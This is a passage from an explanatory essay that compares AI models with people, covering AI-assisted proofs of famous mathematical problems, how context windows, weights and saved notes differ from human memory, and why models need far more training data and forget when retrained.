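That is an ordinary speed for a leading model. The work took only 88 hours because so many agents ran at once, together writing about 410,000 tokens a second. Someone typing one word a second for 2,000 hours a year would need about 13,500 years to write what the agents wrote in that time. No person or human research group works like this, though people did take part. Metz reports in *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* that OpenAI's researchers carried key ideas from one team of agents to another.

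The result was a dense 166-page manuscript. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told NPR that extracting any human understanding from it had been very difficult (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "is not written for humans", but thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

Claude's work on the invariant subspace problem looks much more like that of a good human mathematician who reads a rival's paper and sees how to change the key step. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation that uses complex numbers maps at least one line into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar always holds in Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional setting of quantum physics. Claude proved that it does not by constructing a transformation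 that maps no closed subspace into itself except the zero vector alone and the whole space. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), Claude was working on the proof when, on November 5, it read a construction that OpenAI had published for an easier version of the problem. OpenAI had built its transformation from blocks that it kept apart. Claude linked copies of the same block through small disturbances and had a proof nine days later.

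The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. The hypothesis specifies where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. Claude's plain-language description ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to release it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, said in the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that mathematicians know the proof is correct but "just don't know what the proof is".

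### Links between fields or new concepts

In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas (Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). We would expect language models to find such connections, because they cover far more fields than any one person knows. Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, gives an example of a connection in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*. At a chance meeting, the number theorist Hugh Montgomery showed the physicist Freeman Dyson a formula about the zeros of the zeta function, and Dyson recognized it from the study of atomic nuclei. A model trained on both subjects would not have needed such a meeting to make the connection.

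Several of this year's results fit that pattern or depended on persistence. Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture with a single counterexample. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg called this the kind of thing he would expect from AI, because there are too many candidates for people to check (The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*). In October, an OpenAI model proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found that the model used many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. His first impression of the full proof was that it used "completely different ingredients".

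In Alpöge's account, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof uses both old and new ideas. It derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument for a similar problem about functions. That argument depends on how many times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge thought of combining two methods from a simplified setting and found the right place to apply them. This led to a long chain of known constructions called theta lifts, each of which imitates one of the missing repetitions. Claude suggested the length of the chain, which is about √X links for primes up to X, or about a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. Maynard thinks it is too early to say whether they will see it as a new concept or a very bold use of old ones.

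In his August 2026 essay *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord argues that even if machines could prove theorems perfectly, the most important work in mathematics would remain. He points out that machines took over calculation and then the manipulation of formulas without ending mathematics. He ranks asking the right questions and opening new fields above proof. A statement that takes 300 bits to write down is one of 2³⁰⁰ possible statements, far too many for a machine to find the interesting ones by trying them all. The yes-or-no question already contains 299 of those bits, and the answer supplies only the last. New fields are even rarer than good questions; Ord thinks someone could have explained curved and higher-dimensional space to Euclid in an afternoon, but nobody thought of them for another two thousand years.

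Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without showing that it could ask powerful questions or find new fields, and that those abilities therefore matter less for hard problems than people had assumed.

The newest results support Patel on this point. They also make it harder to accept Ord's view that proving theorems within an established field soon brings diminishing returns, because hundreds of long-standing problems turned out to be within reach in a single autumn. But they barely test Ord's main claim, because people chose the problems, including the Navier-Stokes problem, the invariant subspace problem and the question Riemann posed in 1859. The long proofs do suggest that asking and proving are less separate than Ord makes them. To find a long proof, a mathematician has to decide which intermediate statements are worth trying, and a proof of 17 million lines must contain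 a great many that nobody had written down before. Claude apparently chose a lot of these well, which is some evidence that it can ask good questions, though only in pursuit of a goal that a person had set.

Developers can't easily train a model to open new fields, because the reward may not come for a century. Sanderson's example is the search for a formula to solve equations of the fifth degree. Niels Abel proved in the 1820s that there isn't one. A few years later, Évariste Galois used symmetry to explain why, but his paper was unclear and incomplete, and the French academy rejected it. A program that graded proofs would have scored Abel's higher, but Galois's ideas grew into group theory, which physicists and cryptographers now use. Sanderson doubts that any benchmark will show when AI can do work of that kind. He expects to learn this from mathematicians, when they start saying that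 a model helped them decide what to study.

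## How human and machine memory differ

Someone who works on a mathematical problem for years remembers which approaches have failed and why. A language model that spent all of yesterday on the same problem has no memory of that work today, unless software saved a record for it to read.

Psychologists divide human memory into several kinds. Working memory holds what a person is thinking about now, such as a phone number they are about to dial. Episodic memory holds particular events, along with where and when they happened. Semantic memory holds general knowledge, such as the capital of France, usually without any record of when we learned it. Procedural memory holds skills, such as riding a bicycle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) adds prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at the right moment, such as buying milk when you get to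 the shop. It also counts forgetting as an ability, because outdated facts get in the way of current ones.

These kinds of memory work together. A person who hears that a meeting has moved to three o'clock holds the new time in working memory for a few seconds. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, can store the event after the person hears it once. Over weeks or years, some memories first stored this way become lasting knowledge in the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

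A language model has rough counterparts to most of them:

| Human memory | Closest counterpart in a language model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The context window | The window is vastly larger and keeps the exact words |
| Semantic | The weights | The weights normally stop changing when training ends |
| Procedural | The weights | Practice during use does not improve them |
| Episodic | None built in, though saved notes and transcripts can stand in | The model can use them only once software has put them in the window |

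By default, nothing passes from the window to the weights, so a user could spend three hours explaining a company's filing system to a model without changing them at all. (Developers can train a model further on such conversations, but that is a way of learning and has problems of its own.)

### Working memory and the context window

Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten classic memory tests to 50 people and nine language models. One test was to repeat a list of digits. People managed 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated lists of up to 20 without a mistake. The models were also close to perfect on the other nine tests, which included retelling a story and finding routes on a map they could no longer see.

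Psychologists often put the limit of working memory at about four chunks rather than seven digits, because people group items. The list 1 9 4 5 1 7 8 9 has eight digits, but only two chunks for someone who recognizes the years 1945 and 1789.

The models were also bad at imitating human memory. On the digit test, telling them to answer like a human participant made none of them perform more like people, and reminding them that people forget helped only a few. Making a model write what it had seen into at most four notes and then answer from the notes alone worked better. Even then, the models did not always forget the same things as people. When Wang and colleagues asked unmodified models which documents students would remember best, the models predicted that students would answer every question correctly.

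A context window can hold much more than a list of digits. In 2024, Google offered one that held a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. An adult reading four words a second would need 52 hours to read that much and would remember mostly the gist, whereas a model can often quote a sentence from the middle of it.

A model can't reliably find everything in its context window, though. Finding a passage is easy when the question uses the same words, and harder when it doesn't or when many passages look alike. In NoLiMa, a test published in 2025, models had to answer questions such as which character had been to Dresden, when the text said only that someone lived next to the Semper Opera House. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 99 percent of the time with short texts but only 70 percent at 32,000 tokens. Newer models are much better at this kind of work. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a test in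 which a model had to pick out the right one of eight nearly identical items in about a million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5 percent. A model that misses something in its window hasn't forgotten it in the human sense, because a more specific question may still bring it up.

A whole brain emulation would have the working memory of the person it copied, and its memories would fade as that person's do. High speed would make this worse in one respect. Suppose an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed sends a client a question and gets the answer a day later. Unless someone paused it, it has lived through 2.7 years and may barely remember why it asked. A language model wouldn't have this problem, because the text in its context window doesn't fade while it waits.

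### What kind of memory the weights are

The weights contain a lot of general knowledge, so comparing them with semantic memory is natural. According to one established theory, the brain combines a fast-learning hippocampus with a slow-learning cortex, and the theory's supporters liken neural networks to the cortex.

In *Position*, Park (2026) argues that the weights are more like the memory behind skills and habits. Psychologists call this implicit memory, as opposed to explicit memory for facts and events. Habits form gradually, as repeated success or disappointment strengthens or weakens a response. Training also changes the weights a little at a time, according to how wrong each prediction was. The hippocampus, by contrast, can store an event after one exposure, whether or not it was expected.

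Park gives examples of knowledge that behaves like a habit. ChatGPT-5 correctly stated that a building in the game StarCraft costs 200 units of gas. When a later question assumed that it cost 150, the model accepted the wrong figure and invented a reason for it. Models that learn "A is B" in training also often fail to recall that B is A.

The StarCraft example isn't very convincing, because people do the same thing. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's. Models' failure to reverse facts is better evidence, because someone who has learned that Mary is Tom's mother can normally say who Mary's son is. But models can usually do this too if the fact is in the context window, so the weakness is in how their weights store facts.

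Park also thinks that planning and logical reasoning depend on explicit memory, and that solving hard logical problems by habit alone would be nearly impossible. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is difficult to reconcile with this. Park attributes successes in mathematics to the fact that software can check proofs easily, so a model can keep making suggestions until one works. That explains some of the achievement, but not how well Claude chose the intermediate steps. Either the weights contain something closer to semantic memory than Park allows, or reasoning depends less on explicit memory than Park thinks.

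### The comparison with patient H.M.

In 1953, a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison, whom researchers called H.M., could still hold a conversation and remembered his youth at least in outline, but he forgot new people and events within minutes. People often compare language models with him. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) says that models have a kind of "amnesia" and must relearn the context in every interaction.

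A model that starts a new conversation with a regular user is in much the same position as the amnesia patient H.M. greeting a doctor he had met many times. In both cases, memory holds a lot about the world up to a certain date and very little about what came later.

Within a conversation, however, the model remembers far better than H.M. did. He once kept the number 584 in mind for 15 minutes, but only by constantly working through a memory scheme, and he forgot it soon after he turned his attention elsewhere. A model can still retrieve the number after hours of talk about other things, as long as the text fits in its context window.

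A model with fixed weights keeps neither events nor skills from one conversation to the next, so it retains less than H.M. did. Over three days, he got steadily better at tracing the outline of a star that he could see only in a mirror, though he never remembered having tried it before. *Long-Term Memory-Guided Enhancement for Target Perception in Audio-Language Models* (2026) notes that early studies of amnesia showed people can still learn skills when they can't remember events. H.M. also learned some new facts, very slowly, according to a 2004 study described in *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026).

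Notes also help a model more than they would have helped H.M., who would have had to remember that he owned a notebook and needed to check it. Software can give a model its notes at the start of every session.

### Scores for memory

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure how close a system is, they adapt tests that psychologists use on people. They divide intelligence into ten abilities, such as mathematics, reasoning and visual processing, each worth 10 percent of the total. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent.

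Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. The tests include recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation, summarizing the draft of a novel that the user shared yesterday, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. Each model scored 4 percent out of a possible 10 for retrieving stored knowledge, which is a separate ability. Both could produce words and ideas quickly, but they scored zero for avoiding made-up answers.

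Since the total is a simple sum, a system with full marks for everything else could score 90 percent and still forget everything overnight. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses the same weakness. The choice of average matters because a single zero would lower GPT-5's total from 57 to 0 if we multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root.

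These scores describe the models of 2025. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a later score using the same method. After some technology executives announced in September that AGI had arrived, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra's results with the many tests that researchers have proposed. It found that the model had not been tested on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

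A newer score would also depend on what counts as the system's own memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and searches of saved text as workarounds that hide a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and judge what it can do, regardless of how. A model that reliably found last week's grocery list in a saved file would presumably do well by their standard. They acknowledge that looking up a historical date online demonstrates search rather than memory. At the least, they want the people in the comparison to have the same tools.

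Burnell and colleagues also separate learning from memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues combine. Learning is acquiring knowledge, and memory is keeping it. Suppose a shop tells its AI agent that the price of a lamp has gone up. The agent has failed to learn if it keeps quoting the old price, and failed to remember if it quotes the new price at first but later goes back to the old one. Language models often fail to remember, because they pick up a new fact from the context window at once but lose it when the conversation ends. Burnell and colleagues have not yet scored any real systems, and the profiles in their paper are hypothetical.

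### A project that lasts a week

Developers make up for the missing memory with saved notes, summaries and searches. Suppose an agent spends a week moving a library's catalog into new software. The work produces more text than its context window can hold, and it starts each morning with an empty one.

1. On Monday, the agent reads the librarian's instructions and gets to work. It discovers that the old catalog writes dates with the day first, and that the obvious import tool damages accented letters.
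2. By the afternoon, the window is nearly full. The software has the model summarize the work so far and then replaces the older text with the summary. Engineers call this compaction.
3. In the evening, the agent writes a file of notes on what it has finished, what comes next and how the dates work. It doesn't mention the import tool.
4. On Tuesday morning, the software puts the instructions and the notes into a new window, and the agent carries on.
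5. On Wednesday, the agent needs to know why the librarian wanted two records for one book. The notes don't cover this, but the software saved a full transcript on Monday. A search program compares the agent's question with each passage of the transcript and copies the closest matches into the window. This is called retrieval.
6. On Thursday, the agent looks for a faster method, finds the same import tool and damages the accents all over again.

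A human worker would probably have remembered the damaged accents on seeing the tool, even without deciding on Monday to remember them. The agent could have found them in the transcript, but nothing prompted it to look. If Monday's work came to 400,000 tokens and the notes to 2,000, the agent began Tuesday with half a percent as much text.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without stated rules or goals, show how much memory arrangements matter. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 percent at its highest effort setting when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With the same weights and effort setting, it scored 98.6 percent when the software preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed the record of long runs, and the cost fell from about $26,000 to about $17,000. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*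 that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100 percent with its reasoning preserved.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, gained even more in proportion when it could keep its reasoning, which the official test setup threw away after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had passed the first level under that setup. Sol completed all six levels once its reasoning was kept and old text was compacted. Its overall score rose to 38.3 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted such settings as fair if they are available to every customer and were not designed for the test. So some of the low scores that people had blamed on poor reasoning were partly due to lost memory.

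Agents are not always good at deciding what to write down. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) describes an experiment in which small puzzles returned later with new inputs, and an agent could save effort only if it had kept something useful. The notes that three agent programs made on their own saved almost no effort. One program loaded its notes almost every time a puzzle returned, but they contained only general advice. Another never created its long-term store in 600 sessions. When the researchers told the agents to keep one working program for each puzzle, the agents saved between 17 and 62 percent of the effort they could have saved by learning.

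Keeping everything in the context window can also cause problems, because the log of a long job grows until it overflows the window or distracts the model. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes an agent that plays a card game with hundreds of decisions and is never given its own log. For each decision, the software builds a fresh prompt from the instructions, the current position, relevant rules, summaries of earlier games and saved advice for particular situations. The agent won three games out of ten without the memory parts and six out of ten with the saved advice, while people win 16 percent of games at that level. Ten games are too few to prove much, since a gap at least that large in favor of the saved advice would occur by chance nearly one time in five even if the advice made no difference.

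### Whether notes count as memory

Park thinks that retrieval from saved text is a useful tool but not a memory. Saved text accumulates without links between related facts, so old notes are hard to find and correct. The system also has to select what to save as information arrives, whereas the hippocampus stores a great deal first and sorts it later. A model has no information about what is in its files until software adds the text to its input.

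The second objection is weak, because storage is cheap and software can save a full transcript to sort later. The last is much stronger, and it describes what went wrong on Thursday.

Park's alternative is a memory that works more like the hippocampus. It might have 10,000 units, of which any one event switches on only three. The system strengthens the links between those three after a single exposure. If a later event switches on two of them, the links switch on the third, and the system recovers the whole original event. In people, the word "summer" can bring back a beach, the sound of the waves and the smell of the breeze in this way. With such a system, the sight of the import tool could have brought back the memory of the damaged accents. Park lists eight requirements for it and doubts that anyone will meet them all at once.

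The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known case for counting notes as memory in their 1998 essay "The Extended Mind". They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, just as Inga did, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They argue this holds only if Otto always has the notebook with him, can easily find things in it, and trusts what he finds without checking.

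By those conditions, there is a good case for counting the notes that the agent reads every morning as part of its memory. The case for the transcript is much weaker, because the agent has to think to search it and then ask the right question. The agent also cannot always trust its notes. If the librarian changes the date format on Wednesday and nobody deletes Monday's note, the agent may find both versions on Friday and follow the wrong one. Otto's notebook could mislead him in the same way, and Inga's memory could mislead her too, though less often.

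For a forecaster, what the agent can do on Friday matters more than whether its notes count as memory. By then, a fast human would have four days' experience of the catalog. The agent is closer to a capable newcomer who has read a colleague's handover notes. Newcomers to a software project are often much slower than people who know the code, so better notes might save such an agent more time than a faster chip would.

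## How people and machines learn

People learn a job by doing it, so a newcomer who starts with a colleague's notes is still slow at first and then improves. Critics of the fast-human description often point to two weaknesses in how machines learn, either of which a machine could have without the other. Machines seem to have lower sample efficiency, meaning that they need far more experience than people to reach the same level of skill. Language models also lack continual learning, because they normally stop learning once developers release them.

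### A lifetime of words

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay from June 2026, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At a little over 11 hours a day, that gives the following total by the age of 18:

2,000 words × 11.4 hours × 365 days × 18 years = 150 million words, or about 200 million tokens

Patel puts the training text of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens:

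10 trillion ÷ 200 million = 50,000

100 trillion ÷ 200 million = 500,000

Patel says the difference is nearly a millionfold, but that fits only the top of the range. Even so, someone reading four words a second around the clock would need about 600,000 years to read 100 trillion tokens.

This ratio overstates the difference in sample efficiency, because the model ends up knowing much more than an 18-year-old does. It can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law, which no teenager can do. A fair comparison would measure how much data each needs to reach the same level of skill.

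Some people reply that evolution did part of our training. A child is born with a brain that billions of years of selection have shaped, while a language model starts from random weights. Patel answers that the human genome is too small to hold a trained network. It has about 3 billion letters, and each carries 2 bits because it is one of four chemical bases. The total is 6 billion bits, or one bit for every 17,000 of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. The genome would fit in less than one gigabyte, while a leading model's files take up terabytes.

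The genome therefore can't list the strengths of a brain's connections, but it doesn't need to, because a short set of instructions can produce a large structure. A foal, for example, can stand within hours of birth. Patel accepts that evolution probably found good settings for learning, including what the brain tries to predict or achieve. If so, evolution explains why people learn from so little, but a person is still born with a better way of learning than a language model has.

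The other common reply is that children also see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that sensory experience adds up to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would shrink the gap to between a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold. Counting raw signals instead reverses the gap. At Zheng and Meister's rate of a billion bits a second, a person awake 16 hours a day takes in about 4 × 10¹⁷ bits by age 18, roughly a hundred times as many as 100 trillion tokens of plain text contain.

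Most of those bits are repetitive, since a wall looks much the same from one second to the next. Patel's better argument is that people who are born blind or deaf miss much of this input but are just as intelligent. Deaf people who sign and read may also take in well under 200 million tokens of language. These cases suggest that general intelligence doesn't depend on the quantity of sensory data. They don't show that the senses contribute nothing, because a blind child still hears, touches and moves.

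### Why larger models would not close the gap

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain has perhaps 20 times as many connections as a leading model has weights. It might seem that developers could reach human sample efficiency by building larger networks. The best-known formula for the effect of size says otherwise. DeepMind researchers fitted it in 2022 while building a model called Chinchilla. It gives the average penalty that a model still receives for its predictions after training:

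penalty = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Training takes an amount of computation roughly proportional to N × D. When developers divide a fixed amount of computation between N and D in the best way, slightly increasing N and slightly decreasing D does not change the penalty. That happens when 0.34 times the first fraction equals 0.28 times the second, so the first fraction is 0.82 times the second.

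An infinitely large model would remove the first fraction altogether. The second could then be 1.82 times as large without raising the penalty, and the model would need less text by a factor of:

1.82^(1/0.28) = 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten, which is very little compared with a gap of thousands or more. The calculation extrapolates a curve far beyond the models it was fitted to, and it describes only one way of training. Even so, it gives good reason to think that people learn by a different method, rather than by the same method on a larger network.

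Patel also points out that even a model that already knows a lot needs extensive training to add one more skill. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading rules. In one common training method, the model attempts each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. In an experiment, Patel and the Princeton student Jerry Han compared training texts and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Patel (2026) reports in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that better data accounted for more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did.

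### Training on a child's share of text

A contest called the BabyLM Challenge comes closer to a fair comparison. In *Call for Papers*, Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) invited researchers to train language models on either 10 million or 100 million words from sources modeled on what children hear and read. Another track limited only the amount of text and let entrants choose its content.

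Part of the scoring uses pairs of sentences such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Other parts test comprehension. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entries in the first contest outperformed models trained on trillions of words. So a network can learn most of English grammar from about as much language as a child gets. The enormous training sets of commercial models must mainly provide something else, such as knowledge and the ability to reason.

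The winning entries in the BabyLM Challenge did well because of changes to the network and the training task, not because they learned as children do. Many entrants gave their models simple text first and harder text later, but this mostly didn't help. The rules also let entrants train a model on the same text as often as they liked, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reported that entries using more computing power tended to score higher. Training on the same text repeatedly can partly make up for a shortage of text, whereas children hear most sentences only once.

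The second contest also tested whether sensory data would help machines learn, by adding a track with images as well as words. No entry in that track beat the organizers' own baseline models. Captioned pictures are a poor substitute for what a toddler sees while reaching for a cup, so this result is weak evidence about the value of real experience.

### Practice and generalization

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks a shortage of data is only part of the problem. In a November 2025 interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he said models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other does nearly as well after 100 hours. Most of us would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are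 an extreme version of the first.

Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain how quickly we learn to see and move, since our ancestors needed those skills for hundreds of millions of years. If people also quickly and reliably learn algebra and programming, which our ancestors did not need, he argues that they probably have a better general method of learning. Part of that method may be an inner sense of how well they are doing. A teenager learning to drive notices a bad turn at once, while a model in training may take thousands of steps before a program grades the result.

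Amodei expects models to generalize better as their training broadens. In the early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, he told Patel that OpenAI's first GPT model learned from a narrow collection of fiction and transferred poorly to other kinds of text. GPT-2, trained on a broad selection of web pages, could continue patterns it had never seen, including a list of house sizes and prices. He thinks training on tasks is broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to programming and then to many other tasks.

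We can't decide between them from the mathematical results of autumn 2026, because we would expect Sutskever's first student, who has every known technique ready, to combine old methods in a new proof. A better test would give people and machines a task that neither has practiced.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without stated rules, is an attempt at such a test. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no instructions solved all 135 games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent.

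The score depends on how many actions a player takes to finish each level:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, and a score cannot exceed 100 percent. If that person needed 10 actions, a model that used 20 would score 25 percent, and one that used 100 would score 1 percent. Only moves that change the game count as actions, so the time a model spends thinking between them does not affect its score.

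Scores rose very quickly:

| Release or test | Model | Standard setup | With reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The last figure comes from an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. Small teams are not far behind. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56 percent, using an open program that runs offline.

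Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90 percent. The scoring formula makes that doubtful for an ordinary player, because someone who needed 20 percent more actions than the second-best of ten people would score only 69 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent when its reasoning was kept, which means it used no more actions than a very good human beginner. So the claim that machines need more attempts than people is out of date for games of this kind.

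The games may have been more familiar to the models than to the people. Developers have known the format since March and could have trained on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private test made up of puzzle games, on which Claude Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in an unusual way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, thinks these results are consistent with training on data from the genre. But many of the human players had presumably played video games, so they had practice too.

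In late November, Patel still listed how quickly people master new video games as a key difference from current AIs. That difference may hold for long, fast-moving commercial games, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't resemble.

The games also measure something different from the ratio of 50,000 or more, because a model learns a game's rules from text in its context window, without any change to its weights. It can learn efficiently this way even if it learned very inefficiently during training, but what it learns in the window doesn't last.

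### Why new learning erases old

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) says that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once developers have released them. Developers could let the weights keep changing while people use a model, but new training tends to erase what the model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after they trained a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. The network forgot the first set of sums as it learned the second.

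A toy network with two weights, a and b, shows how this happens. Its answer to a question is the sum of the weights that the question activates.

1. The first question switches on both weights, and the correct answer is 2. Training sets a = 1 and b = 1.
2. The second question switches on only a, and the correct answer is 3. Training raises a to 3 and leaves b alone, because b had no part in the error.
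3. The network now gives 3 + 1 = 4 for the first question, which is wrong.

Weights of a = 3 and b = −1 would give the correct answer to both questions. The training program would have found these weights if it had alternated between the questions, so the forgetting was avoidable. It happened because the questions shared a weight and the program finished training on one before starting on the other.

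To add a year's news to a model without harming its other abilities, developers train it on old and new material together, which is slow and expensive. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to making a driver start again from the first lesson to learn parallel parking.

People forget too, but usually gradually, and learning Spanish doesn't make someone forget algebra. The theory that combines a fast hippocampus with a slow cortex offers an explanation. The hippocampus stores each event in a small group of neurons that has little overlap with the others, so new memories don't overwrite earlier ones. The cortex changes slowly and learns what many experiences have in common. During sleep, the brain replays recent events, often faster than they happened. On this theory, replay lets the cortex practice new memories among older ones, much as a training program could alternate between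 the two questions.

### Learning in the window

Language models can learn quickly from text in their input. OpenAI showed in 2020 that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The model computes each new token from all the text before it, so the examples affect its output. If a prompt explains that a "blick" is a chair with three legs, the model can use the word correctly straight away.

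Amodei thinks broad training and long context windows may together be enough to produce his "country of geniuses", and would at least produce most of it. He grants that nobody fully understands why models need trillions of tokens when people don't, but he thinks it probably doesn't matter. He places pre-training somewhere between evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime. Learning in the context window is like human learning on the job, though weaker and shorter-lived.

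Patel replied with the example of his video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like. A language model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from a transcript, but he can't help it improve the way he would help an employee. Amodei said that programmers at Anthropic rarely complain that a model lacks a year's experience at the company. Patel thinks programming is a special case, because the code contains much of what a newcomer has to know.

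The amount of text is not the main obstacle. At Patel's own rate of 2,000 words an hour, six months of eight-hour working days come to:

2,000 words × 8 hours × 125 days = 2 million words, or about 2.7 million tokens

The largest context windows already hold one to two million tokens. Video would need far more, and long windows use a lot of memory because a model has to store intermediate results for every token. Amodei regards these as engineering problems.

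Patel's deeper objection is that a record of six months' work is not the same as six months' experience. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagines a student who tries the saxophone once and leaves notes for the next student, who has never played either. However many students pass on notes this way, none of them will play well at the first attempt. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he adds that people compress what they learn instead of keeping an ever-longer transcript, which helps them see general patterns.

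Patel's saxophone example favors his argument because written notes are especially bad at conveying physical skills. A new bookkeeper can learn a lot from a predecessor's notes. But many office skills consist of judgments that nobody has put into words, such as which of two good jokes suits an audience. A model with a long enough context window might infer these from hundreds of past decisions, and ARC-AGI-3 shows that models can now infer unstated rules. Testing whether they can infer Patel's taste in jokes is harder.

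### Attempts at continual learning

The most widely used way to change a model after training is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Suppose one layer of a model is a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, or 100 million in total. LoRA might add the product of two thin grids, 10,000 by 8 and 8 by 10,000. Together they have 160,000 numbers to train, or 0.16 percent as many. Removing the addition restores the original model exactly. But such a small addition can hold only modest changes, and training a second skill into it can erase the first.

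In another approach, a 2017 method called elastic weight consolidation, the training program estimates how much each weight contributes to old tasks and makes the important ones harder to change. This stops working once most of the weights are important to some old task.

Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, resembles the brain's division of labor. A small memory network runs beside a large one with frozen weights. The small network changes its own weights during use, most of all when the input is surprising. Google followed it in November 2025 with Nested Learning, which also borrows ideas from the brain.

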